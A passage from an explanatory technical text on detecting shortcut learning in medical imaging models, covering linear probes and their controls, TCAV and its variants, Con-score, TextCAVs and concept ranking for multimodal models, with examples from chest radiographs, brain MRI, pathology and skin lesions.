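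They also examined the arrangement of the activations with principal component analysis. Its first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, its second is the direction at right angles to the first along which they vary most, and so on. In the multitask network, sex dominated the first component, disease was clearest in the second, and race appeared mainly in the third and fourth. In the disease-only network, disease dominated the first component. Plots of that network's activations showed no obvious pattern for race or sex, but younger patients clustered on the "no finding" side, as one would expect.

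Glocker and colleagues took this as a sign of scenario B, with reservations. Small shifts can be hard to see in plots, and statistical tests found some. Black patients' scores for pleural effusion had a different distribution from White patients' scores (p = 0.00025). In the disease-only network, Black patients also differed from both other groups along the second component, which differed somewhat between images with an effusion and images with no finding (p = 0.01). The multitask results have a further weakness, because a network trained with race labels may organise its activations quite differently from the disease-only network being examined.

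Finding no visible pattern in one network also doesn't rule one out in another. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* applied the same analysis to the same CheXpert images with a foundation model, a large pre-trained network whose activations other developers reuse. The differences by sex and race were larger than in a network trained on CheXpert. If race can be read from a foundation model's activations, this matters even if no output uses it yet, because a disease layer later trained on top of the model can use it.

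### Balanced test sets and pleural effusion

Another approach is to compare error rates between groups without looking at the activations. Glocker and colleagues used one threshold for all patients, chosen so that 20% of all images without a given label would wrongly receive it. For the label "no finding" in CheXpert, the false-positive rate was 23% for Black patients and 20% for White patients. A false positive for this label means the model classifies a sick patient as healthy.

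Such a gap can arise even if the model doesn't use race. In CheXpert, Black patients were 56 years old on average and White patients 64, and 33% of Black patients' images showed a pleural effusion, compared with 41% of White patients' images. A model that performs equally well on Black and White patients of the same age with the same disease can still have different overall error rates for the two groups when their ages and disease rates differ. Networks trained on one collection and tested on the other produced much the same gaps, which also suggested that the gaps came from the test images.

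The team therefore resampled the original test sets so that the racial groups were equal in size and matched in age and disease prevalence. The gap for "no finding" then disappeared in CheXpert, where the false-positive rate was 20% in all three groups. In MIMIC-CXR, the rate for Black patients fell from 25% to 21%.

The gap for pleural effusion remained:

| Balanced test set | Group | Effusions detected | False positives | AUC |
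|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | White | 78% | 21% | 0.87 |
| CheXpert | Asian | 80% | 21% | 0.88 |
| CheXpert | Black | 72% | 18% | 0.85 |
| MIMIC-CXR | White | 85% | 22% | 0.89 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Asian | 82% | 22% | 0.88 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Black | 80% | 16% | 0.90 |

In MIMIC-CXR, the network gave Black patients lower scores but ranked their images no worse than those of White patients, so a lower threshold for Black patients would detect more effusions but also produce more false positives. In CheXpert, the network was also slightly worse at distinguishing Black patients with an effusion from those without one.

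Reliance on race is only one possible cause of this gap. Only 7% of the CheXpert images came from Black patients, so the network had fewer examples from this group to learn from. The labels may also be wrong more often for some groups, for instance because doctors systematically misdiagnose them, and resampling cannot correct that. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the networks used race and left the cause open. The probe cannot distinguish these explanations, because race is equally readable under all of them. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* therefore measures encoding and unequal performance separately and tests whether they are correlated.

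### Is a Parkinson's classifier a site classifier?

The hospital or research centre a scan came from is often a more useful shortcut for a model than race, because centres can differ greatly in how many of their scans come from patients. *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification* (Souza, Winder and colleagues) studied 1,880 brain MRI scans from 41 centres, 867 of people with Parkinson's disease and 1,013 of healthy people. One centre's dataset, OASIS, included only healthy people, while another project mainly recruited newly diagnosed patients.

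Their network distinguished patients from healthy people with 74% accuracy. The team then froze it and retrained only the last layer, as in SPLIT. The new layer identified the patient's sex with 75% accuracy, the centre with 71% and the scanner model with 79%.

The result for sex is weaker than it appears, because men made up 65% of the test scans and a probe that always answered "male" would have scored 65%. The actual probe recognised 92% of the men but only 45% of the women. The results for centre and scanner are stronger, because there were 41 centres and 19 scanner models to distinguish. For comparison, *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts* reports 85% accuracy for a network trained specifically to identify the centre from this type of scan. A network trained only to detect Parkinson's disease therefore appears to keep much of the information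 about where a scan came from.

Souza and colleagues also asked whether the centre helped to explain the network's diagnoses. They used mediation analysis to divide the association between the true and predicted diagnoses into an indirect part, which passes through the centre that the probe assigned to the scan, and a direct part. For the centre, the two parts were almost equal (1.499 and 1.490). For the scanner, the indirect part was smaller than the direct part (0.728 against 2.003). Sex was not associated with the diagnosis in these data, so the team did not run the analysis for it.

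They took these results as evidence that the network uses the centre and the scanner as shortcuts, but there is another explanation. The probe and the disease layer use the same activations. Suppose the network responded only to real anatomical signs of Parkinson's disease. A probe trained to identify the centre would still learn that scans without these signs are more likely to come from OASIS, and scans with them from a centre that recruits patients. The centre it predicted would then partly reflect the diagnosis and would look like a mediator, even though the network used no trace of the scanner.

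An investigator could reduce this problem by training and testing the probe only on scans of healthy people from several centres. If the probe still identified the centre, signs of Parkinson's disease could not be the reason. It might instead be detecting age, if the centres recruited healthy people of different ages. It also would not show whether the network's diagnosis depends on the centre.

### Controls for a probe

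An AUC of 0.80 means little without the same probe's score on a network that had no chance to learn the attribute. The most basic control is an untrained network, which shows how much of the attribute can still be read after random weights transform the image. The result depends heavily on the network's design. In Glocker and colleagues' experiments on CheXpert, the race AUC with random weights was between 0.67 and 0.75 for DenseNet-121 and between 0.58 and 0.65 for ResNet-34, so the untrained network should have the same design as the one under test.

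A network trained in another domain is a stricter control than an untrained one, because it has useful visual features but has never processed a medical image. If the disease network started from pre-trained weights, those weights are the best choice. The difference between the disease network's AUC and the control's then estimates what training for the medical task added. Souza and colleagues report neither control. Scanner differences affect the brightness and texture of a whole scan, so an untrained network might well identify many of the scanners. Without its accuracy, we cannot say how much of the 79% comes from training for Parkinson's disease.

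To measure how well a probe can score by chance, the investigator keeps the activations, shuffles the attribute labels among patients and trains the probe again. Its AUC should be close to 0.5 on new patients but can be much higher on the images used to fit the probe, as in the earlier coin-toss example. Repeating the shuffle many times gives the range of chance scores, which is especially useful when the probe set is small or the attribute is rare.

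The shuffling should be done by patient, because one patient often has several images. CheXpert contributed about three per patient in these experiments. If images of the same person end up in both the training and the test data, a probe can score well by recognising the person. This is realistic, since Banerjee and colleagues trained one of their networks to recognise patients. Giving each patient one random label across all their images reveals such a leak as an AUC above 0.5, while giving every image its own random label doesn't reveal it. Glocker and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping each patient's images in a single subset.

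These controls separate what the network learned from what a probe could get from the images themselves, from general visual features or by fitting noise. They don't show whether the model's output depends on the attribute.

### When a linear probe fails

A network cannot use information that it does not have, but a failed linear probe does not prove that the information is missing.

Suppose an image comes from a portable scanner whenever two activations in an early layer have the same sign, and from a fixed scanner whenever their signs differ. As with the striped and plain animals earlier, no straight line separates the two groups. A later layer can still compute |a₁ + a₂| − |a₁ − a₂|, which is positive for portable-scanner images and negative for fixed-scanner ones. A linear probe would fail on the early layer but succeed on the later one, so we can infer little from a probe's failure on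 an early layer about what the rest of the network can use.

A linear probe's failure to read an attribute is more informative in the last layer before the output. The disease score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so the probe could have learned the same sum. If the score tended to be higher for one group, a well-fitted probe would perform at least slightly better than chance.

A probe can miss a scanner's effect on the disease score if the effect runs in opposite directions in different groups. For example, a portable scanner might raise the score of young patients by 1 and lower that of old patients by 1. If the groups are otherwise alike, the effects cancel on average, and a probe that predicts the scanner from the score has an AUC of 0.5, although the scanner changes every patient's score. Fitting a separate probe for each age group would reveal the effect.

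A probe can also fail because it was trained on too few images. Gichoya and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues, which retrained the final layers of an existing network on 1,296 radiographs and reached an AUC of only 0.66 for attributes such as race. A whole network trained on a large collection can reach 0.97 or more for race, so the low AUC does not mean that the radiographs lacked the signal.

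A non-linear probe would detect some information that a linear one misses, but a flexible probe can also learn to recognise the attribute by itself. In the extreme case, the probe could be an entire network trained on the raw pixels. It would predict race almost perfectly, but the result would describe only the radiographs, because no disease model would be involved. Souza and colleagues list their restriction to a linear layer as a limitation, but also defend it because such a layer cannot build new features. An investigator who uses a non-linear probe should run the same probe on an untrained network, where a high score would show that the probe is largely learning to recognise the attribute by itself.

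## Measuring whether the output responds to the direction

The directional derivative introduced earlier can show whether the disease score responds to a small step along the concept direction because, unlike a probe's AUC, it depends on the weights that produce the score.

### From a derivative to a score

Kim and colleagues call this derivative the sensitivity of a class to the concept. For class k, an image x with activations **a** and a concept direction **v** of length one, it is

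S(x) = ∇h_k(**a**) · **v**.

Here h_k is the score for class k, normally the logit, which is the number the network converts to a probability. If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), then S(x) = 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. A step of 0.1 along the direction would raise the logit by about 0.014.

The TCAV score is the share of class k's images for which S(x) > 0. A score near 1 for "portable scanner" in a pneumonia model would mean a small step towards "portable" raises the pneumonia score for nearly every pneumonia image. A score near 0.5 means the step has no consistent effect. A score near 0 usually means the step lowers the pneumonia score, but it can also mean the step has no effect, because a zero derivative counts the same as a negative derivative.

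### The significance test

Even random images yield a direction, and any direction yields a score, so Kim and colleagues fit the direction many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random negatives each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one of their networks, the "dotted" concept scored high for zebras in one layer, but they discarded it because it failed the test.

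Random directions score 0.5 on average. If the positive and negative images are both drawn at random from the same collection, swapping the two groups reverses the direction and turns a score of s into 1 − s (unless some derivatives are exactly zero), so scores of s and 1 − s are equally likely.

An alternative is to compare the concept's scores directly with those of random image sets. *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology* (Sauter, Lodde and colleagues, 2022) does this with 100 runs and a significance level of 0.01. In medical imaging, the random sets should contain the same kind of image as the concept set. If the positives are radiographs of men and the negatives are everyday photographs, the direction will mainly separate radiographs from photographs, and radiographs chosen without regard to sex could pass the test just as easily.

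Testing many attributes requires a stricter significance threshold. Testing 20 attributes in five layers takes 100 tests, and at a threshold of 0.05, about five will be significant by chance even if the model uses none of the attributes. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0005 here. Kim and colleagues divided by only two. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), Janizek, Xu and colleagues tested tens of thousands of concepts and divided by the number of concepts. For 20,000 concepts, the threshold would be 0.0000025.

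This correction protects less than it seems to, because the investigator chooses the number of runs. Suppose the average score is 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs. The t-test gives a p-value of about 0.4 with 20 runs and about 0.00001 with 500, although the effect is just as small. The runs also reuse the same positive images, so they cannot show whether other images with the attribute would give a similar result.

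A more demanding test counts how many random sets score at least as far from 0.5 as the attribute does. With n random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so reaching 0.0005 requires at least 1,999 sets. With this test, extra runs make the estimate more precise but do not make a negligible difference significant.

### Signs without sizes

The TCAV score counts the signs of the derivatives and ignores their sizes. Three invented models show what this leaves out.

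| Derivative for the images of the class | TCAV score | Average derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 for every image | 1 | 0.001 |
| 2 for 40% of images, −0.001 for the rest | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 for half the images, −1 for the other half | 0.5 | 0 |

The first model has the highest possible score, although the attribute hardly affects its output. The second depends heavily on the attribute for 40% of its images, but an investigator would probably read its score of 0.4 as a weak negative effect. In the third, the attribute affects the output for every image, but neither summary shows this, just as a probe can fail to detect a scanner that has opposite effects on young and old patients. Averaging the absolute derivatives would show the effect.

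The size of a derivative also needs a scale, and a useful one is the distance between the average activations of the images with and without the attribute. If that distance is 3, a derivative of 0.001 corresponds to a change of about 0.003 in the logit, which would move a probability of 50% to 50.1%. A derivative of 0.5 corresponds to a change of 1.5, which would move it to 82%. These figures are only a rough guide in a non-linear network because they assume that the derivative stays the same over the whole distance.

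One variant of the score is |TCAV − 0.5|, the distance from the neutral value. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 both give a distance of 0.4, which suits an audit of whether the output depends on sex in either direction. The variant is still based on a count of signs, and it gives zero for the third model in the table. It also makes noise look like importance. If a neutral attribute scores 0.3 in one run and 0.7 in the next, the average score is 0.5, but the distance is 0.2 both times. Investigators should average the scores before taking the distance.

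### The last layer

In most classifiers, the logit is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, **w**_k · **a** + b_k. Its gradient is **w**_k for every image, so the derivative along **v** is always **w**_k · **v**, and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. In a layer with 1,024 activations, two vectors are almost never exactly perpendicular, so even a meaningless direction will score 0 or 1. The variant |TCAV − 0.5| is 0.5 for every attribute, so it cannot rank them. Comparing the score with random sets does not help either, because every random set also scores 0 or 1.

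The size of **w**_k · **v** is still informative. Dividing it by the length of **w**_k gives the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For two random directions in 1,024 dimensions, the absolute value of the cosine is typically about 0.03. Directions fitted to real activations are not spread evenly over the space, so directions fitted after shuffling the attribute labels are a better baseline.

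### Unstable scores and α-TCAV

Wenkmann and Garreau point out that the same concept may have a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. As the number N of random images grows, the variances of the direction and of each derivative fall in proportion to 1/N. But the variance of the TCAV score may not fall if some images have a true derivative of zero, because tiny errors in the direction then determine whether their derivatives come out positive or negative.

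Schnoor and colleagues describe this with a simple model, in which the measured derivative for one image follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²/N. The image then counts as positive with probability

p = Φ(√N μ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and the variance of this yes-or-no result is p(1 − p). If μ is above or below zero, p approaches 1 or 0 as N grows, and the variance disappears. If μ is zero, p is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25 however many images the investigator collects.

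The usual remedy is to average the scores of several directions, each fitted to a different batch of images. With s batches, the variance of the average falls roughly as 1/s. If the total number of images is fixed, however, using more batches leaves fewer images in each, so the individual directions become noisier and the average score moves towards 0.5.

Schnoor and colleagues propose α-TCAV, in which each image contributes Φ(αS(x)) to the score instead of 0 or 1, where S(x) is the derivative along the concept direction and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. As α grows, the score approaches the ordinary TCAV score, and as α approaches zero, every image's contribution approaches 0.5. For each image, they estimate τ, the standard deviation of the derivative due to uncertainty in the direction, and set α = 1/τ. The contribution is then Φ(S(x)/τ), which under their model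 and a flat prior is the probability that the true derivative is positive. If S(x)/τ is 0.1 in one run and −0.1 in the next, the image's contribution to the ordinary score changes from 1 to 0, but its contribution to α-TCAV changes only from 0.54 to 0.46. A smaller α reproduces the multi-batch method's average score using a single direction, with no larger variance under their model.

Tests of the method used bird photographs, with ten attributes, ten species and 250 refitted directions per setting. The ordinary score consistently varied the most. The smoothed scores produced almost exactly the same ranking of attributes as the older methods, so they offer little benefit to an investigator who only wants a ranking.

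The calibrated version also does not solve the problem of negligible effects, because it compares the derivative with the uncertainty in the direction and not with anything clinically important. If S(x) is 0.001 and τ is 0.01, the image contributes 0.54. With a thousand times as many images, τ falls to about 0.0003 and the contribution rises to 0.999, although the effect is no larger. Schnoor and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing also cannot correct a direction that points towards the wrong thing.

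### The Con-score in brain imaging

DeepRepViz, the tool by Rane and colleagues, combines how well a variable can be read from the last layer with how closely its direction matches the one that the output uses. Their Con-score ("concept encoding") for a variable c is

Con(c) = R² · |cos θ|.

R² comes from a linear model that predicts c from the last layer's activations, and categories such as sex use a similar measure. θ is the angle between that model's weights and the output layer's weights. Because the output layer is linear, cos θ is the output's directional derivative along c's direction divided by the length of the gradient. The Con-score, which ranges from 0 to 1, therefore keeps the relative size of the derivative, which TCAV discards, but drops its sign.

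Rane and colleagues first simulated eight datasets, each with two input features, a label, and a second variable. The score was highest when the boundaries for the label and the variable lined up and the variable was easy to predict. They then trained networks for three tasks on MRI scans of 12,000 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and scored eight variables for each task.

| Task | Variable with the highest Con-score | Con-score |
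|---|---|---|
| Chronic alcohol use or none | Sex | 0.35 |
| Time taken on a trail-making test, a cognitive task | Age | 0.30 |
| Sex | Total brain volume | 0.18 |

The alcohol network explained only 2.6% of the variation in drinking, and most of the people it classified as heavy drinkers were men. Since neither R² nor |cos θ| can exceed 1, a Con-score of 0.35 means both were at least 0.35. The activations therefore carried much more information about sex than the output carried about drinking. The trail-making network was also weak, explaining 6.6% of the variation in completion times, and it tended to predict longer times for older people. These are plausible signs of reliance on sex and age, but the true reliance was unknown because the team did not alter the traces of either in the scans.

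The paper's motivating example of a scanner confound comes from an earlier study of Alzheimer's disease. In that study, most patients were scanned at 3 tesla and most healthy people at 1.5 tesla, and the network classified everyone scanned at 3 tesla as high-risk. The Con-score for a scanner variable would use the same formula as for sex.

The formula has two weaknesses. First, the networks in this study had only three activations in the last layer. The average absolute cosine between two random directions is 0.5 in three dimensions, but about 0.025 in 1,024 dimensions. A Con-score of 0.3 is therefore much easier to reach by chance in a small layer than in a large one, provided the variable can be read from both. Second, the score relies on the weights of a fitted model, which can point in the wrong direction. In the earlier example with two activations, an output equal to a₂ would receive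 a Con-score of 0.71, although the attribute has no effect on it.

Rane and colleagues suggest that correcting a model for a confounding factor should reduce that factor's Con-score to zero. In the same example, an output of a₁ + a₂ already has a Con-score of zero, even though it depends on the attribute.

### A retinal model and a test with captions

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). The concepts were signs that doctors look for, such as microaneurysms and scars from laser treatment. For grade 4, TCAV scores were high for signs relevant to that grade and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 also had a fairly high score.

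The network's true reliance was unknown here. The grade 1 result fits the network's errors, since the network often classified grade 1 eyes as grade 2. The doctor the team consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight at grade 1. But agreement with a doctor's expectations is weak evidence that a score describes the network correctly, because a network can reach the right grade in ways a doctor would not expect. It is also ambiguous whether laser scars count as "relevant", because they are evidence of earlier treatment for the disease, as a chest drain is.

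The same paper includes a test in which the correct answer is approximately known. Kim and colleagues wrote captions onto photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, varying how often the caption matched the picture. They then measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions, which should drop if the network relied on the caption. The TCAV scores followed this accuracy closely. For cabs, all four networks appeared to rely mainly on the picture by both measures. For cucumbers, both the accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture rose as the captions became less reliable. Fifty people who saw heatmaps of two of the networks identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

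### A red square in cancer tiles

Sauter and colleagues ran a similar test in pathology. They drew a small red square in the upper left corner of every image tile containing intra-epidermal carcinoma, an early skin cancer, and trained a network to distinguish these tiles from tiles without cancer. The network classified all the test tiles correctly.

They then used automated concept-based explanation (ACE), which finds its own concepts. ACE cuts the images into segments, groups segments with similar activations, and computes a TCAV score for each group. It found four significant concepts for cancer, one of which consisted of red squares. Each of the four had a score of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.0 over 100 runs.

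The square was a planted shortcut, and the perfect accuracy suggests that the network used it. The team did not report how the network performed on cancer tiles without the square, so it is unknown how much the network relied on it. The other three concepts also scored 1.0, so the score did not distinguish the square from them. A pathologist would have to look at the four groups of segments and notice that one was not tissue.

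The scores may have been at their maximum because of the layer used. Sauter and colleagues took activations from fully connected layers near the output, and their other results resemble those expected from a linear last layer. In another experiment, one concept scored 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.29, as it would if the score were 1 in 91 of 100 runs and 0 in the rest. The concept that was not significant in the red-square experiment scored 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.48. That is close to the largest possible spread, so most runs must have scored near 0 or 1.

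A second experiment used a more realistic confounding factor. All the melanoma slides came from one collection and all the slides of other skin cancers from another, with different staining and scanning, and the team did not correct the colour differences. The network was again right every time. ACE found one significant concept, with a score of 1.0, and all of its segments came from the same collection. The team noted that this was hard to see from the segments alone, and confirmed it by checking the source of each one.

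In the first attempts, some TCAV scores favoured the wrong class because ACE fills the area around each segment with grey, and the networks treated the segment's outline as a sign of cancer. Training the networks with random grey patches over parts of the images fixed this. Cropped or edited concept images can therefore distort a score if the network has never processed similar images.

### Concept directions from text

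Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, derived concept directions from text instead of concept images. They trained a linear map to the activations of the network under test from the embedding space of BiomedCLIP, a vision-language model that places images and text in a shared space. Passing a sentence such as "the patient has a pacemaker" through BiomedCLIP and then the map gives a direction. Because they worked in the last layer before the output, they could compute the output's derivative along each direction without any images and rank sentences by its size.

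The researchers trained two networks to detect five findings in MIMIC-CXR radiographs. Before training one of the networks, they removed every patient who had atelectasis but no support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, so all the remaining patients with atelectasis had a device. For each network, they ranked 5,000 sentences from radiology reports and examined the top 50 for atelectasis.

| | Standard network | Biased network |
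|---|---|---|
| Top sentences about support devices | 13 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Top sentences related to atelectasis | 28 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| AUC for atelectasis, ordinary test set | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The team knew the kind of reliance in this experiment, and the AUC gives independent evidence of it. The biased network's AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.81 when the team made the same selection in the test set. The change in the sentences was much more obvious than the 0.05 drop in AUC on the ordinary test set, which a developer might easily have overlooked.

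An auditor of a commercial model has no unbiased version to compare it with, which makes a result like the standard network's 13 device sentences hard to interpret. The network may have used devices to some extent, which is plausible for hospital radiographs. But Nicolson and colleagues also list errors in the map between the two models and noise in the gradients as possible causes of unexpected sentences, and they could not distinguish between these causes. Some sentences will also rank in the top 50 even if the network uses none of the concepts.

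### Machine-made labels for multimodal models

Janizek and colleagues extended the approach to large multimodal models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Their method, visual concept ranking, has four steps:

1. A vision-language model scores how well each concept word matches each image in the probe set.
2. A penalised linear regression predicts those scores from the multimodal model's activations. Its weights, scaled to length one, are the concept direction.
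3. The sensitivity is the average derivative, over all images, of the log-probability that the model answers "malignant" (or another chosen answer).
4. The procedure runs again on resampled probe sets, and a t-test compares the sensitivities with zero.

The average derivative keeps the size of the effect, but the t-test has the same weakness as Kim and colleagues' test. More resampling makes a tiny effect significant without adding any images.

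To check the method, the researchers fine-tuned OpenFlamingo-4B on synthetic images with eight pairs of features, such as red and green or square and circle. They knew how much the model relied on each feature because they could change the feature directly and measure the effect on the output. Over 800 conditions, the correlation between sensitivity and true effect was 0.53. It was above 0.6 for six of the pairs, but not significantly positive for left and right or top and bottom. For two of the pairs, the expected concept names gave no significant result, and the researchers used others, such as "loops" for empty shapes. An auditor who didn't know the true reliance would have had less reason to look for a better name.

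Another experiment, more relevant to confounding, used a feature that was negatively correlated with the label in training but positively correlated with it in the probe set. The derivative-based method found the correct direction of the effect in 92% of 60 trials. A method that only correlated concepts with outputs was right in 18%, because it picked up the association in the probe set. This is good evidence for using derivatives when an auditor's images come from a different hospital than the training data.

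For skin lesions, the team examined a smaller model, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct. Concepts named "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin) raised the probability of "malignant". The images that scored highest on these concepts showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. One or both concepts were significant for dark skin whether or not the prompt included worked examples, but for light skin only when it did not.

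The model's true reliance was unknown, so the researchers tested it by adding blue and purple dots to computer-generated skin images. The dots affected the output in the three situations the ranking had identified, but not in the fourth. On chest radiographs from CheXpert, a concept named "wiring" was among the most important for telling normal images from abnormal ones. The highest-scoring images showed pacemaker wires and electrocardiogram leads. Janizek and colleagues describe their method as a way to generate hypotheses that people must then check.

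### What a significant score establishes

A significant score shows that a very small step along one fitted vector in one layer changes the output in a consistent direction. A model relies on an attribute if changing the attribute's trace in the image would change the output, and this effect can differ from that of a small step.

For example, suppose an activation a is 0 without a chest drain and 2 with one, and the output equals a until a reaches 1, then stays at 1. Removing the drain lowers the output from 1 to 0. But a small change in a around 2 doesn't affect the output, so the derivative is zero for an image with a drain. If every image in the class shows a drain, the TCAV score is 0, even though the model relies on the drain completely. This is a particular risk for strong shortcuts, because nearly all images in the class already have the attribute.

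Scores can also differ between layers. In a network where each layer receives input only from the one before it, anything that influences the output must pass through every layer. If the model relies on the scanner, every layer must carry some information about it, though not necessarily along a single direction. A significant score in one layer and none in the next is therefore more likely to reflect a poorly fitted direction or a local effect than a model that relies on the scanner only in some layers. Choosing the layer with the strongest score would be misleading.

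The published tests give better evidence that these methods detect a strong shortcut than that they avoid false alarms. In the training data, the red square appeared on every cancer tile and no others, and every patient with atelectasis had a support device, so a useful method should find both shortcuts. A team could estimate the false alarm rate by drawing the square on half the cancer tiles and half the healthy ones, so that it does not predict the label, and counting how often it still receives a significant score.

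## When a direction carries more than its label says

Whoever assembles the probe set names the concept direction, but the direction can also encode something the name leaves out. For example, a direction for chest drains can point partly towards the disease the drains treat, and a "site" direction can point partly towards a disease that is more common at one site.

### Two sites with different disease rates

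Suppose a layer represents site and disease separately, so that an image's activations are

**a** = s**u** + d**v**.

Here s is 1 for images from site B and 0 for images from site A, d is 1 for patients with the disease and 0 for the others, and **u** and **v** are perpendicular vectors of length one. At site A, 20% of patients have the disease, and at site B, 80% do. The average activations are 0.2**v** at A and **u** + 0.8**v** at B, so the difference of means is

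**u** + 0.6**v**.

Dividing by its length, √1.36, gives a "site" direction of about 0.86**u** + 0.51**v**.

A model that uses only **v** outputs d. Its gradient is **v** for every image, so its derivative along the "site" direction is always 0.51. Because this derivative is positive, the TCAV score is 1. An investigator would conclude that the model relies on the site, although changing s from 0 to 1 has no effect on the output.

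The significance test does not detect this error, because every refit draws images from the same two sites. With 50 images per site, the difference in disease rates averages 0.6 and varies by about 0.08 between refits, so practically every refit gives a positive derivative.

Fitting the direction within one disease class solves the problem. Among patients with the disease, the averages are **v** at A and **u** + **v** at B. Their difference is **u**, and the model's derivative along **u** is 0. Using only patients without the disease gives the same result.

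A classifier does better than the difference of means here, but it is not immune. Without noise, s alone separates the sites, and a support vector machine returns **u**. If we add independent noise with variance σ² along both **u** and **v**, a least-squares classifier returns a direction proportional to

**u** + [0.6σ² / (σ² + 0.16)] **v**,

where 0.16 is the variance of d within each site. Noise makes the site's own trace less reliable, so the patient's disease status becomes a useful clue to the site. With σ² = 0.16, the derivative is 0.29, and it approaches 0.51 as the noise grows.

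### A formal definition of entanglement

Nicolson and colleagues call a direction **v**₁ for one attribute entangled with a second attribute if

**a**⁺ · **v**₁ > **a**⁻ · **v**₁

for every image **a**⁺ that has the second attribute and every image **a**⁻ that lacks it. In the two-site example, the four kinds of image have these positions along **u** + 0.6**v**:

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
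| Without the disease | 0 | 1 |
| With the disease | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Within each site, images with the disease lie further along the direction than images without it, so the direction meets the definition. If we pool the sites, the direction fails, because images with the disease at site A (0.6) lie behind images without it at site B (1). Real activations overlap, so an AUC is more practical than a rule that a single image can break.

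An AUC pooled across sites can also mislead. With equal numbers of images from the two sites, even the pure site direction **u** has an AUC of 0.80 for the disease, because most patients with the disease are at site B. Within a single site, the AUC is 0.5 for **u** and 1 for **u** + 0.6**v**. To find out whether a site direction also carries information about the disease, investigators should therefore compare patients with and without the disease at the same site.

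Nicolson and colleagues studied entanglement by training networks on three versions of Elements, a synthetic dataset of shapes with different colours and textures. In the first version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, triangles were the only red shapes, and in the third, red and triangles always occurred together. For each version, they measured the cosine of the angle between the "red" and "triangle" directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine showed no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, the two directions were almost as similar as refitted directions for the same concept.

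The team then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and shape. When all combinations were equally likely, only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high across several layers. When triangles were the only red shapes, "red" scored high too. The team attributes this to entanglement, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images containing a striped triangle. This accuracy suggests entanglement but doesn't prove it. Red guarantees a triangle in this version, so the network could recognise every striped triangle and still score the red ones somewhat higher. Recolouring a triangle and comparing the scores would show whether it does.

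Directions for mutually exclusive attributes often had negative cosine similarity with each other. The "red" direction, for example, also meant "not blue" and "not green". A direction for one make of scanner may similarly include the absence of the other makes in the probe set, so its meaning could change if a hospital buys a scanner of a new make.

### Disagreement between layers

A direction can also change its meaning from one layer to the next. If f is the part of the network between two layers, the consistency condition mentioned earlier requires that directions **v**₁ and **v**₂ in those layers satisfy

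f(**a** + **v**₁) = f(**a**) + **v**₂

for every image. Nicolson and colleagues prove that, if f is smooth, this requires f to be a linear function plus a periodic function that repeats with every step of **v**₁. A trained network is very unlikely to have this form. The team also searched directly for the **v**₂ that came closest to matching a given **v**₁, and some error always remained.

The scores can therefore contradict each other across layers. In Elements, probes for shape were more than 93% accurate in every layer. Yet for the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next. In a network trained on everyday photographs, "striped" raised the scores for tiger and leopard in the penultimate layer, while earlier layers suggested no sensitivity to stripes.

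To measure how much the layers agree, the team took p, the share of layers in which a concept scored above the average for random directions, and computed |2(p − 0.5)|. The result is 1 if all layers agree, 0.5 if three of four agree, and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for the photographs, so most layers agreed. But 23% of the values for Elements and 14% for the photographs were 0.5 or lower.

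### Dependence on position

A direction depends on position if images with the attribute in one place lie further along it than images with the same attribute elsewhere, as in the earlier example of stripes that always appeared on one side. To check for this in a convolutional layer, an investigator can arrange the direction's entries back into the layer's grid and compute the length of the vector at each grid point. Nicolson and colleagues call these lengths spatial norms. Where the norm is near zero, that part of the image contributes almost nothing to the derivative.

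Averaging the norms over many refits can hide the problem. One direction may depend on the left side and another on the right, so their average looks uniform. The investigator should also look at the norms of individual directions.

Position dependence can also be useful. For the class "striped triangles on the left", directions fitted to stripes or triangles on the left scored high, while directions fitted to stripes or triangles on the right often scored no differently from random ones. The same comparison could show whether a chest radiograph model responds to a marker only in the corner where it usually appeared in training.

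### Concept directions for skin lesions

*Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used concept directions to correct models that classify magnified photographs of skin lesions (dermoscopic images) as melanoma or benign. In the public collections ISIC2019 and ISIC2020, dark corners are much more common in melanoma images than in benign ones. The paper also cites an earlier finding that a model trained on common skin-lesion datasets reached an AUC of 0.73 even when the lesions were completely covered.

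Yan and colleagues' method first searches for confounding factors that nobody has named in advance. It computes heatmaps for a sample of images, combines each heatmap with its image, and groups similar combinations. A person then inspects the groups and labels them, for example as "rulers" or "dense hairs". The team fitted a direction for each of these factors and for 12 clinical concepts that dermatologists had annotated in another dataset. They report that about 20 to 70 example images per concept were enough.

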